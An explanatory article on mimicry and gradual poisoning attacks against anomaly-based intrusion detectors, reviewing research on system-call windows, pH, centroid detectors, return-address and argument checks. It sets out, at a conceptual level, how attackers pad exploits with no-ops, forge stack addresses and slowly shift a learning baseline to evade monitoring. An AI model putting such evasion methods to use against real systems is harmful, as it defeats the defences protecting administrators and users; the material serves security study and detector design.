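# Mimicry and gradual poisoning attacks on anomaly-based intrusion detection

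## How does an anomaly detector learn what is normal?

An intrusion detection system is software that watches a computer or network for signs of a break-in and warns an administrator when it finds any. It complements passwords, permissions and firewalls, on the assumption that some intruders will get past them. An anomaly-based system, or anomaly detector, uses data to learn a model of normal activity on the machine or network it protects. This model is called the baseline, and the detector raises an alarm when activity departs from it.

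Attackers can get around such a detector in two ways. In a mimicry attack, they alter the attack so that it still does harm but the detector classifies it as normal. In a poisoning attack, they supply data that the detector will learn from, which shifts its baseline in their favour. Gradual poisoning, also called a boiling-frog attack, shifts the baseline in steps small enough that the detector classifies each one as normal.

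Host-based detectors record what happens on a single computer, such as which files a program opens, while network-based detectors examine the traffic between computers. Either kind can work from signatures, which are stored patterns of known attacks, or from a baseline of normal behaviour. Somebody must study an attack before it can have a signature, and Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, considered signature schemes trivial to bypass because a slightly varied attack no longer fits the pattern. A baseline requires no prior knowledge of the attack, but a detector that uses one can also flag harmless behaviour that is unusual.

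Dorothy Denning described a general model of anomaly detection in 1987, in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. Denning's system keeps statistical profiles of how users normally behave, compares the computer's activity logs with those profiles, and treats a marked departure as a possible intrusion. Systems built on user profiles typically updated them to follow gradual changes in a person's habits, so only an abrupt change caused an alarm. The early designers had honest users in mind, but this adaptation also made slow poisoning possible.

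### Windows of system calls

Programs behave more consistently than people, who are erratic and change their habits. In the mid-1990s, a group at the University of New Mexico moved the baseline from users to programs. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another process. They watched only programs that run with high privileges, because an intruder who takes over one of these can control the whole machine. They kept only the order of the calls, ignoring their timing and details such as which file was opened.

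A whole run of a program may never repeat exactly. Over short stretches, though, the order of calls is very consistent, because the code that issues them does not change. The detector therefore stores short stretches. Suppose a program makes these eight calls while nobody is attacking it:

open, read, write, close, open, write, read, close

Sliding a six-call window along this trace one call at a time gives three sequences (calls one to six, two to seven and three to eight), which the detector stores as its baseline. At run time, it slides the same window along each new trace and counts the sequences that are not in the baseline. If an intruder takes over the program and its eighth call becomes "fork" (start a new process) instead of "close", the first two windows match and the third does not, so the count is one out of three. In the middle of a long trace, a call that never occurred in training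 would add six to the count, because six successive windows would contain it.

This version became standard under the name stide, for "sequence time-delay embedding". The looser 1996 original stored look-ahead pairs rather than whole sequences, recording which calls had followed each call one place later, two places later and so on. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) switched to exact sequences of ten calls.

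The first tests were small but encouraging. To train the detector on sendmail, a program that delivers e-mail, Forrest and colleagues sent 112 artificial messages designed to exercise as many of its normal functions as possible. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairs at a window of six. In known attacks on sendmail and a printing program, between 0.3 and 4.2 percent of the pairs in each trace were new. Traces of other ordinary programs differed from the sendmail baseline by roughly 5 to 32 percent. The attacks were therefore detectable, but the differences they produced were small. The researchers expected to miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen account, and any attack that succeeds while the privileged program makes its usual calls.

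The window length of six came from experiment, and for some years nobody could say what was special about it. In 2002, Tan and Maxion traced it to a single recording in *Why 6?*. They defined a minimal foreign sequence as one that is absent from the training data even though every shorter piece of it is present. For example, the made-up trace above contains "open, read" and "read, close", but never "open, read, close". A detector with a window of two would miss that three-call sequence, while one with a window of three would catch it. In tests on artificial data, stide detected a minimal foreign sequence only when its window was at least as long as the sequence.

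Tan and Maxion then searched the New Mexico recordings. All but one of the attack traces they listed contained a foreign sequence of length two. The exception, a recording of an attack on sendmail, contained only one minimal foreign sequence, which was six calls long. Without that recording, six would not have appeared to be the right length. A defender cannot work out the right length from normal data alone, because foreign sequences appear only in the traces still to be tested. Tan and Maxion also cautioned that nobody had shown that the six-call sequence came from the attack. It might have been harmless behaviour missing from the training data.

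### Distance from an average

Stide gives a yes-or-no answer for each window. Many other detectors turn each event into a list of numbers, that is, a point in space, and measure how far it lies from the usual. The simplest of these is the centroid detector, which Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, chose for mathematical study because security applications had used it widely. Given training points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the detector computes their average, the centroid:

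$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

It raises an alarm for a new point $x$ if

$$\lVert x - c \rVert > r$$

where the double bars stand for distance and $r$ is a fixed radius. Normal behaviour is thus everything inside a ball around the average.

Suppose a detector describes each session on a server by two numbers, the megabytes sent and the files opened, and has seen three sessions: (2, 4), (4, 4) and (3, 7). Their centroid, or average, is (3, 5). If the detector accepts sessions within a radius of 3 of the centroid, a session at (5, 7) passes because it is about 2.8 away, while one at (7, 8) is 5 away and raises an alarm. Real detectors use far more numbers per event, and kernel functions let the same rule draw boundaries much more complicated than a ball.

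### Thresholds and errors

The radius is an example of a threshold, the anomaly score above which a detector raises an alarm. In a window-based detector, the score may be the number of unseen windows. Hofmeyr and colleagues also used the number of positions in which a new window differs from the most similar stored one, so a window that nearly matches counts for less than one that is completely unfamiliar.

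At any threshold, the detector can raise an alarm on harmless behaviour (a false positive) or miss an attack (a false negative). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Hofmeyr and colleagues measured false positives on a printing program that served 77 computers at MIT. They chose the highest threshold that would still catch the one attack they had, and got about one false alarm per hundred print jobs, or two a day. Doubling the training data halved the rate. Some of these alarms were still useful, such as one from a print job so large that the log file ran out of disk space. Because they had only one attack to test against, they could learn little about false negatives.

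The choice of baseline also affects how many false alarms a detector raises and how much room it leaves for mimicry. Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, compared the original pairs with exact sequences on recordings of a program that looks up internet addresses. With a window of six, exact sequences gave 9.07 false alarms a day and pairs gave 0.26. Pairs gave fewer because they accept more sequences as normal. After the same training, the exact method accepted 958 sequences and the pairs method accepted about 9.4 million, nearly all of which were absent from the training data. This gives an attacker many more sequences in which to disguise an attack, and Inoue and Somayaji acknowledged that pairs may be more vulnerable to mimicry.

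Longer windows narrow the choice again, but they can also cause more false alarms. In later results, lengthening the window from six calls to ten raised the exact method's false alarms from about 9 a day to 34. This contradicts Tan and Maxion's earlier view that an overlong window would waste computing power without harming accuracy.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on who has to read them. Hofmeyr and colleagues preferred to risk false negatives because using several detectors makes a missed attack less likely, but their false alarms add up. For example, if an intruder must pass three detectors that each miss one attack in ten, the chance of evading all three is one in a thousand. This calculation assumes that the detectors miss attacks independently, and an attacker who designs one attack to evade all three may well succeed.

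### Why the baseline keeps changing

The 1996 detector could not update its baseline, but normal behaviour changes over time for legitimate reasons, which is called drift. Administrators install new software, users come and go, and network traffic varies with the time of day. A detector with a fixed baseline will raise more and more false alarms as the system changes. Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, thought it infeasible to eliminate false positives, partly because of drift and partly because computers keep producing legitimate behaviour that nobody has recorded before.

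The system pH, short for "process homeostasis", was an extension to Linux that monitored every running program using the look-ahead pairs method, with a default window of six. Instead of raising an alarm, pH slowed the suspect program down. The delay doubled with each additional anomalous call among the last 128, so an isolated anomaly caused almost no delay, but a burst nearly stopped the program.

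pH kept two baselines for every program, one in force and one candidate. When a new pair appeared, pH added it to the candidate. The candidate replaced the baseline in force when the administrator ordered it, when the candidate had stayed stable for long enough, or when the program's total number of anomalies passed a set limit, in which case pH treated the odd behaviour as the new normal.

Somayaji and Forrest designed pH to erase its candidate baseline if more than 12 of the last 128 system calls were anomalous, so that it would not learn a burst of strange behaviour as normal. They also advised administrators to keep the limit on total anomalies below 10 while a system was new, then raise it to at least 20 to stop pH from learning attacks by itself. These precautions work against attacks that come in bursts, like all those the group had studied. Anomalies spread thinly over time never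 trigger the erasure, but they still count towards the total at which pH accepts them as normal.

A centroid detector faces the same choice in a simpler form. If it remembers every point it has ever received, each new one moves the average less than the last, and the baseline gradually stiffens until it can no longer follow drift. Many designs therefore keep a fixed number of points, $n$, and let each new point $x$ replace an old one, $x_i$. The centroid then moves to

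$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - x_i)$$

The rule is the same whether the new point comes from an honest user or an attacker trying to move the centroid towards an attack.

### What the attacker knows

Analysts of these systems usually assume a well-informed attacker. The assumption has a long history in cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a security mechanism must not depend on keeping its workings secret. Wagner and Soto also argued that once many sites use a detector, its source code will almost certainly leak.

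A detector's baseline is harder for an attacker to obtain than its algorithm, because each site learns its own baseline. Forrest and colleagues had hoped that this would be a strength, since an attack that worked at one site might fail at the next. Wagner and Soto replied that system software behaves much the same on machines with the same version and configuration. An attacker can collect baselines from several such machines and keep only what they have in common. The result will be incomplete, but the attacker needs only enough normal behaviour to disguise the attack. For network detectors, Kloft and Laskov noted that someone who can listen to the protected application's traffic gets roughly the data the detector trains on.

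Hofmeyr and colleagues compared baselines for the same printing program at MIT and at New Mexico. The two shared only 141 sequences, 29 percent of one baseline and 40 percent of the other. The sites differed greatly (one had 77 computers and the other had one), so this comparison does not test the matching machines that Wagner and Soto had in mind. Still, the small overlap suggests that an attacker who knows the full baseline is a worst case, more realistic for standard installations than for unusual ones.

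### Attacks on a fixed model and attacks on learning

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced a classification of attacks on learning systems that later work on intrusion detection adopted. It first separates attacks by whether they influence training. A causative attack changes the model through the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves the model unchanged and uses probing or offline study to discover what it will let through. The classification also separates attacks by the damage they do. Integrity attacks make the detector pass intrusions as normal, while availability attacks cause so many errors that the detector becomes useless and an administrator may switch it off. Finally, an attack may be targeted, aiming to get one particular intrusion past the detector, or indiscriminate, aiming to get any intrusion past it.

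In these terms, as Kloft and Laskov pointed out, mimicry is an exploratory integrity attack and poisoning is a causative integrity attack. A mimicry attack must fit within what the detector already accepts as normal, and Wagner and Soto got a working one past the detector pH. Poisoning requires a detector that is still learning and a way to send it data. Anyone who can send requests to a public web server can add to what its detector learns from, without breaking into the training store.

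An administrator who has collected clean training data can prevent poisoning by freezing the baseline. Mimicry remains possible, and false alarms increase as normal behavior drifts from the baseline. Barreno and colleagues described the alternative, continuous learning, as more flexible but potentially easier to attack through the training data, and they warned that such attacks may be difficult to detect when they are gradual.

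## How can an attack pass as a program's normal behaviour?

The idea of mimicry came from an attempt to eliminate false alarms. In *Intrusion Detection via Static Analysis* (2001), David Wagner and Drew Dean derived a program's permitted system calls from its code instead of learning them from recordings. Their model was imprecise and allowed some "impossible paths", sequences of calls the real program could never make. An intruder who had taken over the program could follow one of these paths to do harm without raising an alarm. As Inoue and Somayaji recounted in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (2006), Wagner and Dean raised this only as a potential problem, and their remedy was a more precise model.

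A baseline learned from short windows of system calls also accepts sequences that the program never makes. In 2002, Wagner and Soto devised a general test for mimicry and tried it on pH, the Linux detector that slows suspect programs down. Anil Somayaji, who built pH with Forrest, had suggested in a dissertation that year that evading it might be possible in principle but difficult in practice. Forrest's group had modelled its detectors on the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. The word "mimicry" continues the analogy, because a successful mimic passes as "self".

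### Sources of the attacker's freedom

Wagner and Soto divided an attack into two phases. The intruder first takes control of a program (penetration) and then uses it to harm the rest of the system (exploitation). Intruders often take control through a buffer overrun, in which they send a program more data than it has reserved space for, and the surplus overwrites memory that controls what the program does next. The overrun itself makes no system calls, so a detector that watches only system calls records nothing unusual until exploitation begins.

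An attack can do some harm without making any system calls. A hijacked web browser could hide every headline about one political party, and a hijacked mail program could change "is" to "isn't" in every third message from a chief executive. System-call monitoring cannot detect this kind of attack, but Wagner and Soto thought it could do only limited damage to the rest of the machine.

An intruder who wants to do more must make system calls. The simplest precaution is to let the program run normally, simulate the detector alongside it, and wait for a moment when the harmful calls would match the baseline. Such a moment may never come. After the attack, the program's next calls may look abnormal if it resumes its work, and somebody will probably notice if it freezes. Wagner and Soto suggested making it crash in a way that looks like an ordinary bug, since administrators often see such crashes.

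Most programs can take many paths, depending on their input, and the intruder can improve the odds by steering the program down one that suits the attack. The intruder can even discard the program and issue the calls it would have made, with the harmful ones inserted at the right point. The intruder can plan all of these calls in advance, and they only have to match the baseline, even if the real program could not have produced them in that order.

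Detectors like pH also ignore the arguments of a system call, such as the name of the file to open. Opening a harmless library file and opening the password file both appear in the record as "open". An intruder who needs a particular file can therefore wait until the program opens any file and substitute the name of that particular file. Wagner and Soto knew of only one host-based detector that looked at arguments, Wagner and Dean's, and it checked only a few of them.

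An intruder can also pad an attack with no-ops, which are calls that have no effect on the intruder's goal and serve only to make the record look normal. Some calls are no-ops by nature, such as the one that returns the program's own identification number. Wagner and Soto found that an intruder can turn nearly all the others into no-ops by supplying an invalid argument. The call then fails and changes nothing, but the detector records it as if it had succeeded. They listed only six Linux calls that an intruder might be unable to neutralise this way, and four of those would rarely interfere with an attack even when they took effect. That leaves two possible obstacles, the call that ends the program and the one that puts it to sleep.

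Finally, different calls can have the same effect. An intruder can often read a file in more than one way, change the order of some steps, or merge several repeated calls into one. If the baseline allows the program to start a copy of itself, the intruder can also divide the attack between the two copies, which most detectors monitor separately.

### A test for mimicry

With so many options, a defender cannot judge by inspection whether a detector is safe. Wagner and Soto therefore turned the question into a calculation. Let $\Sigma$ be the set of all system calls and $\Sigma^*$ the set of all finite sequences of them, or traces. Then define two sets of traces:

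$$A = \{T \in \Sigma^* : \text{the detector accepts } T \text{ without an alarm}\}$$

$$M = \{T \in \Sigma^* : T \text{ achieves the attacker's goal}\}$$

A mimicry attack exists exactly when the two sets have a trace in common:

$$A \cap M \neq \varnothing$$

Any trace in both $A$ and $M$ is such an attack, so if somebody can describe the two sets precisely, a computer can search for one.

A small example with letters in place of system calls shows how the sets can meet. Suppose that a detector has recorded two normal traces, "c a b e" and "a b d". The attacker needs c and, at some later point, d, and can use the other letters as no-ops. Going straight from c to d fails, because d never directly follows c in the recordings. The attacker can instead try "c a b d", which the program has never produced either. The outcome depends on the length of the detector's window:

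| Window length | Sequences in the baseline | Sequences in "c a b d" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ca, ab, be, bd | ca, ab, bd | accepted |
| 3 | cab, abe, abd | cab, abd | accepted |
| 4 | cabe | cabd | alarm |

The attack begins like the first normal trace and ends like the second. Both traces contain "a b". A detector with a window of three checks each call against only the two before it, so after "a b" it accepts either e or d, whether or not there was a c earlier. A detector with a window of four raises an alarm because its window also covers the c.

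The longer window can also cause false alarms. Suppose an honest user makes an unusual request, and the program responds with "c a b d" for the first time. The detector with a window of four raises the same alarm as it would for the attack, because the two traces are identical. It detects a new combination of familiar parts, but nothing in the record shows whether that combination is harmful.

### Why the search is fast

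Real baselines contain thousands of sequences, and an attacker can add any number of no-ops, so the set of candidate traces is infinite. The search is still manageable because finite automata can describe both $A$ and $M$. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states. It moves between states as it reads each symbol, and it accepts a sequence if it finishes in an accepting state.

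Whether a detector with a window of six accepts a call depends only on that call and the five before it. Each state of the automaton for $A$ therefore stands for five successive calls, and each six-call sequence in the baseline gives a permitted move from one state to the next. Any other call leads to an alarm state that the automaton cannot leave. The starting state is the last five calls the program made before the intruder took control, so it depends on the vulnerability.

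The automaton for $M$ keeps track of how much of the attack is complete. If the attack consists of the calls $M_1, M_2, \dots, M_n$ and $N$ is the set of usable no-ops, the traces in $M$ are those that fit the pattern

$$N^*\, M_1\, N^*\, M_2\, N^* \cdots N^*\, M_n\, N^*$$

where $N^*$ means any number of no-ops, including none. In the letter example, the pattern is $N^*\, c\, N^*\, d\, N^*$, and three states are enough: nothing done, c done, and both done. Wagner and Soto showed that automata can also represent substitutions, such as replacing one way of reading a file with another.

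The computer runs the two automata side by side to find a trace in both sets. Each combined state records the recent calls and the attacker's progress. With a window of three, the trace "c a b" leads to the combined state "last two calls a b, c done". From there, e leads to a dead end, but d completes the attack without an alarm. With a window of four, the state records the last three calls, "c a b". The baseline allows only e after them, so the search fails.

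The search ends even with an unlimited supply of no-ops because it never has to visit the same combined state twice. Its running time grows only polynomially with the sizes of the two automata. The first automaton, $A$, needs to cover only the sequences of system calls that occur in the baseline, not all 320 billion possible sequences of five drawn from 200 different calls. In practice, Wagner and Soto had a few thousand states for $A$ and about half a dozen for $M$. These made a few tens of thousands of combined states, and the search took less than a second.

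The same method can handle detectors that tolerate some unfamiliar sequences. If a detector raises an alarm only at the seventh mismatch, the automaton must also count mismatches from zero to six, which makes it about seven times as large. Another proposed rule raises an alarm when at least six of the last 20 windows are unfamiliar. The automaton must record which of those windows were unfamiliar, and Wagner and Soto calculated that this multiplies the number of states by 60,460. Either kind of tolerance helps the attacker because it adds traces to $A$.

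A defender can run the search too. If it finds nothing, no trace that fits the pattern can pass, however many no-ops the attacker adds. The experiment on pH showed that this guarantee can be weak, because it covers only the variants included in $M$.

### The experiment on pH

Wagner and Soto chose pH because it was the only detector of its kind whose source code they could obtain. They trained it on a file-transfer server, using hundreds of large downloads over two days. They picked a publicly available attack on that server, more or less at random, and confirmed that pH detected the unmodified attack. Before the later tests they retrained pH from scratch, so that it could not have learned the attack as normal.

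The attack made 15 system calls after it took control. They gave the intruder full privileges, broke out of the directory to which the server was confined, and started a command shell through which the intruder could type further commands. Nine of the calls were identical steps up the directory tree, and a single call could replace them. This reduced the sequence to seven calls, so Wagner and Soto searched for a trace containing those seven with any number of no-ops between them.

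The first search found no such trace, because no path through the baseline led from the point where the intruder took control to three of the seven calls. One of the three created a directory, and the other two were used to start the command shell. Any trace with one of these calls would cause at least one mismatch, however many no-ops the intruder inserted.

Wagner and Soto then changed the attack to use an existing directory instead of creating one, which also leaves fewer signs. They dropped the shell, which is convenient but unnecessary if the intruder decides beforehand what to do with the stolen privileges. Instead, the attack added a secret administrator account to the password file, through which the intruder could return later. The new attack needed eight calls, and this time the search found a trace. It was about 135 calls long, and well over 90 percent of it was padding.

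The trace caused no mismatches, so the attack did not depend on pH's tolerance for occasional anomalies and would pass at any threshold. Wagner and Soto checked the result with stide, which is stricter than pH because it compares exact sequences rather than look-ahead pairs. Stide also found no mismatches. Once the software was ready, finding the trace took only a few hours of work with the search program.

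The original attack, before its goal was changed, did not get through, and Wagner and Soto conceded that their example would have been more convincing without modifications. But an intruder who wants to do harm can choose among many ways of doing it. A defender who tested only the original attack would have found that $A$ and $M$ did not intersect and might have wrongly concluded that the server was safe.

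Wagner and Soto never turned the trace into a working exploit or ran it against a machine protected by pH. Inoue and Somayaji later wrote that the two had "demonstrated an exploit" against pH, which is too strong. Wagner and Soto showed only that the detector's baseline accepts a harmful trace. An intruder would still have to fit code for about 135 calls into the space the vulnerability provides, and make each no-op fail harmlessly on a real machine.

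They did not test a newer version of pH, which came out after they had finished their work and uses windows of nine calls instead of six. A longer window would remove some traces from $A$, as in the letter example, but one would have to run the search to know whether it would remove all the harmful ones.

### Real exploits in a detector's blind spot

Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002) achieved the same result in a different way in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, published a month before Wagner and Soto presented their paper. They began with the detector's weaknesses and altered common attacks to exploit them. According to Inoue and Somayaji, these were the first mimicry attacks implemented, and they grew out of Tan and Maxion's study of window length.

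That study had shown that stide misses any minimal foreign sequence longer than its window. Such a sequence is new, but all its shorter parts are familiar. The trace "c a b d" is a minimal foreign sequence of length four, so a detector with a window of three misses it. An attacker who knows the window length can rearrange an attack until every minimal foreign sequence in it is longer than the window. Tan, Killourhy and Maxion did this with existing exploits, and the detector no longer detected the attacks while they were under way.

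Any trace that stide accepts but that appears nowhere in its training data must contain a minimal foreign sequence longer than the window, because stide would have detected one that fit within the window. Wagner and Soto's automated search therefore looks for traces in the same blind spot that Tan and colleagues reached by studying the detector and adjusting their attacks to it.

Different detectors miss different anomalies. Tan and Maxion compared stide with a Markov detector, which estimates how likely each event is given the events just before it. They generated a million symbols of artificial training data, inserted foreign sequences of two to nine symbols into test data, and ran both detectors with windows of two to 15. The Markov detector caught every foreign sequence, even with windows too short for stide to detect them, because the sequences consisted of rare pieces that each made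 up no more than half a percent of the training data. Stide ignores how often a sequence occurs in the training data.

The Markov detector is still not safe from mimicry. A trace assembled from common pieces would contain little that the detector would flag, although Tan and Maxion did not test this. The attacker would have fewer pieces to choose from, however, because not all familiar pieces are common.

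Tan and Maxion also pointed out that later processing cannot recover an anomaly that the detector has missed. Many systems add up mismatches over a stretch of the trace to decide whether to raise an alarm. If every window matches, the total is zero no matter how the administrator adjusts the alarm rule.

### What the results prove and what they assume

Both groups exposed a flaw in how these detectors represent behaviour. A collection of short sequences also admits new traces assembled from the same parts, and some of these are harmful. Better training data cannot fix this, because each additional sequence in the baseline can only add traces to $A$. The baseline in the pH experiment came almost entirely from large downloads. Longer training on a server with more varied users would reduce false alarms, but it would leave an attacker at least as many sequences from which to build an attack.

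Inoue and Somayaji extended the argument to every practical detector. In their model, a perfect detector would observe the complete state of the machine, including its memory and devices, and know which states are safe. Real detectors observe only a few features, so each observation covers many possible states. Let $S$ be the set of states that are truly safe and $B$ the set that the detector treats as safe. There is room for mimicry if

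$$B \setminus S \neq \varnothing$$

meaning that $B$ contains states that are not in $S$. False alarms come from the opposite difference, $S \setminus B$, the safe states that the detector does not recognise. If a designer shrinks $B$ without giving the detector any new information, the room for mimicry may shrink, but some safe states will probably drop out as well. Recording more about each call, such as its arguments, can separate harmful states from safe ones that used to look the same. However, a detector that learns from examples then needs more of them to cover normal behaviour.

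Wagner and Soto assumed that an intruder exploiting the flaw could enter undetected and had a good approximation of the target's baseline. They did not test how well an attacker could predict another machine's baseline, or estimate how many vulnerabilities give an intruder enough control and enough space for code to carry out a long disguised sequence. They studied one attack on one program, using one detector and one operating system in its default configuration. By their own account, this was enough to show that a risk exists but not to assess how large it is.

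Inoue and Somayaji thought the field had given mimicry too much weight. They considered a low false-alarm rate and broad coverage of attacks at least as important, and argued that designers had sacrificed both to resist mimicry. Somayaji had a stake in this as one of the creators of pH, but the argument has some merit. The mimicry attacks of 2002 require the intruder to run code inside the program, and most of the attacks in Forrest's original 1996 experiments did not involve this. In one of them, the intruder started the mail program sendmail with an option that left it unable to work out where to deliver a message, so it wrote the message to a fixed fallback file. The intruder had already made that file name point somewhere else. Because sendmail ran only its own code, the intruder could not insert no-ops or choose the order of the system calls.

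The mix of attacks in 1996 is a weak guide to what attackers will do once a detector is widely used, though. Wagner and Soto expected attack-script writers to add evasion techniques as soon as they had a reason to. The script chosen for their experiment, for example, tried by default to break out of a confined directory, and the same code appeared in many scripts for unrelated vulnerabilities. Such confinement was weak protection, but it had become common enough that attackers routinely included code to escape it.

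## Does recording more about each system call stop mimicry?

The mimicry attacks of 2002 worked because stide and pH recorded only the order of system calls, not which part of the program made each call or what arguments it passed. Over the next few years, researchers built detectors that checked one or the other, and others looked for ways around them.

### Checking where a call comes from

When one function in a program calls another, the computer stores a return address, the place in the code where the first function will resume. Together these addresses make up the call stack, which shows the chain of functions that led to a system call. In 2001, R. Sekar and colleagues proposed recording the place in the program from which each system call came. Feng, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2003) extended this to all the return addresses on the stack. They reported that their detector caught some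 attacks that other approaches missed, with a similar or lower false-positive rate.

These checks rule out the easiest no-ops. An intruder typically injects code into the program's memory and runs it from there. Under stide, the injected code can make any harmless call that fills a gap in the sequence. A detector that checks return addresses raises an alarm at such a call because it did not come from the program's own code. The intruder can instead jump into the program's code and let it make the call, but the program then resumes at the return address the detector has just checked. An intruder therefore seemed able to make only one undetected call this way before losing control, and most attacks need several.

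Return addresses also distinguish calls that would otherwise look the same. Suppose a program uses one function for opening files in two places, first to open a settings file and then read it, and later to open a log file and then write to it. Both "open" calls come from the same instruction, so a detector that records only that instruction and the call before it will accept either "read" or "write" after any "open". If it also records return addresses, it can tell the two places apart and raise an alarm when a "write" follows the opening of the settings file.

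Gao, Reiter and Song (2004), in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, measured how much recording more about each call helps. They trained detectors on between four and nine million system calls from each of four server programs: two file-transfer servers, the Apache web server, and a version of Apache confined to one directory. The detectors differed in what they recorded about each call, whether they grouped calls that always occur together, and how many previous calls or groups they remembered. Gao and colleagues then searched exhaustively for the shortest undetected sequence that would add a secret administrator account to the password file.

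On the confined version of Apache, a detector that recorded return addresses and remembered one previous call still accepted a 28-call attack. When it remembered two, it blocked every attack sequence, but a detector that remembered two and recorded only each call's place in the program still let one through. The attacker must also supply the false return addresses, which took up a few kilobytes in some tests on one of the file-transfer servers and may not fit in the space a vulnerability provides. Checking return addresses made compiling Linux take about 6 percent longer, and Gao and colleagues recommended that detectors always check them.

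Gao and colleagues also showed how to defeat the check. The detector reads the return addresses from the program's memory, and an intruder can write to that memory. They filled the stack with addresses the detector would accept, and arranged for the program's own code to return control to the intruder after each call, so the intruder was not limited to one call. On a small program written for the purpose, the attack evaded their own versions of Sekar's and Feng's detectors, as well as one built by Feng's group.

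Gao and colleagues proposed placing a program's functions at random addresses so that an attacker would not know which addresses to forge. They acknowledged that code already running inside the program could search its memory for the addresses. Randomisation would therefore complicate the attack, and might make it too large for the available space, but would not rule it out.

Gao's group had worked out by hand how to regain control after a system call. In *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues (2005) described a tool they wrote to do this. It examines a program's machine code and calculates which values in memory an intruder should change so that the program will return control after the call. With it, they evaded Sekar's and Feng's detectors on all three of the small vulnerable programs they tested.

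The tool was also tested on three widely used servers, starting from 100 randomly chosen places in the code of each. It found a way to regain control from 83 places in the Apache web server, 93 in a file-transfer server and 88 in a mail server. Most of the failures happened because the tool reached the end of a function and could not determine where the program would go next, which a real attacker could often find out. Only six of the 300 attempts failed because the tool had exhausted its search.

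These rates are for regaining control, not for completed attacks. Kruegel and colleagues did not break into the three servers, and a real vulnerability would let an intruder in at a particular place rather than a random one. They also assumed that the attacker already had a harmful sequence of calls whose order the detector would accept. Their method leaves the attacker with the problem of finding such a sequence, which Wagner and Soto had solved for pH. In *Static Analysis on x86 Executables for Preventing Automatic Mimicry Attacks*, Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi (2007) responded with a defence that analyses the protected program's code in advance, using a map of the paths the program can take.

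### Checking what a call asks for

In 2006, Giffin, Jha and Miller examined what an attacker can get past stide, which ignores arguments, in *Automated Discovery of Mimicry Attacks*. They described an attack by its effect on the operating system, such as letting anyone change the password file, whereas Wagner and Soto's intersection test needed a known attack and a list of its variants. They wrote a simplified model of the system and specified how each call changes it. They then used a model checker, a program that explores every reachable state, to search for any sequence of calls that stide would accept and that would produce the forbidden effect.

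They tested four programs that had known vulnerabilities and had appeared in earlier mimicry research: the file-transfer server wu-ftpd, the backup tool restore, the network tool traceroute, and passwd, which changes passwords. For each, they tried up to four goals:

| Attacker's goal | wu-ftpd | restore | traceroute | passwd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a command shell with full privileges | missed | missed | detected | detected |
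| Write to the password file | missed | missed | missed | normal behaviour |
| Let anyone change the password file | detected | detected | detected | missed |
| Take ownership of the password file | detected | detected | detected | missed |

"Missed" means that the model checker found an attack that stide would accept. It found one in seven of the 15 cases, in about two seconds or less each time. In the other eight, it proved that no sequence of calls would work, which took up to 75 seconds because the search had to cover every possibility. One of the attacks on restore was new, because earlier researchers, working by hand, had not tried every goal on every program.

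The results for wu-ftpd also depended on the training data. Wagner and Soto had found no way to start a command shell without a mismatch, but Giffin and colleagues found one against a baseline built from Forrest's recordings. Their proofs depend on the simplified model of the operating system, which they wrote by hand and did not verify. The attacks assume that an intruder can make any calls from the moment the program starts, but a real vulnerability may allow less. Giffin and colleagues did not test detectors that check return addresses or arguments, although they designed their method to handle more detailed models than stide.

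Giffin and colleagues were not surprised that stide missed so much, since nearly every substantial program opens a file and then writes to it. If the detector ignores arguments, an attacker can do the same to the password file undetected. *On the Detection of Anomalous System Call Arguments* (Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues, 2003) had already proposed learning what normal arguments look like. The same group developed the idea further in a later paper, *Anomalous System Call Detection* (Mutz, Valeur and colleagues). Their detector ignores the order of calls and evaluates each one separately by its arguments. For text such as file names, it checks the length, the mix of characters and the overall structure. For values that normally come from a short list, such as user numbers, it checks whether the value is on the list.

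The length check shows how such a model works. During training, the detector calculates the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the lengths of an argument. A new argument of length $l$, if longer than the mean, gets the score

$$p(l) = \frac{\sigma^2}{(l-\mu)^2}$$

The score for an argument's length comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can fall far from its mean, whatever its distribution. A lower score means a more unusual argument. If file names have a mean length of 20 characters and a variance of 25, a name of 30 characters scores 0.25 and one of 120 characters scores 0.0025. Adding characters to a suspicious argument does not help the attacker, because it lowers the score further. The detector combines the scores from all the checks into a single probability that the call is anomalous, and in the tests it raised an alarm when that probability exceeded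 50 percent.

Mutz and colleagues compared the argument detector with four detectors based on system-call sequences, using recordings MIT's Lincoln Laboratory made in 1999 to evaluate intrusion detection. The recordings contained 25 buffer-overrun attacks on four programs. The argument detector caught all 25 and raised 39 false alarms. Of the four sequence-based detectors, Forrest's method missed three attacks and raised 208 false alarms, and the other three missed between two and 12 and raised between 116 and 179. On the research group's mail server, the argument detector raised 15 false alarms in five days after two days of training.

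Padding an attack with no-ops does not hide it from this detector, because the harmful calls keep the same arguments. Many of the no-ops would also stand out because their arguments are invalid. Mutz and colleagues tested the detector on the original exploit behind Wagner and Soto's mimicry attack, and it flagged 86 of the exploit's calls. They argued that it would flag the same calls in a disguised version, but they did not test one.

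An attacker can still choose arguments that look normal. The detector's structure check reduces each run of lowercase letters in a file name to a single symbol, so "/etc/passwd" and "/tmp/notes" have the same structure. The other checks may distinguish such names, but only if they differ in length or mix of characters. Mutz and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could imitate normal arguments and suggested running their detector alongside one that checks call sequences, so that an attack would have to get past both.

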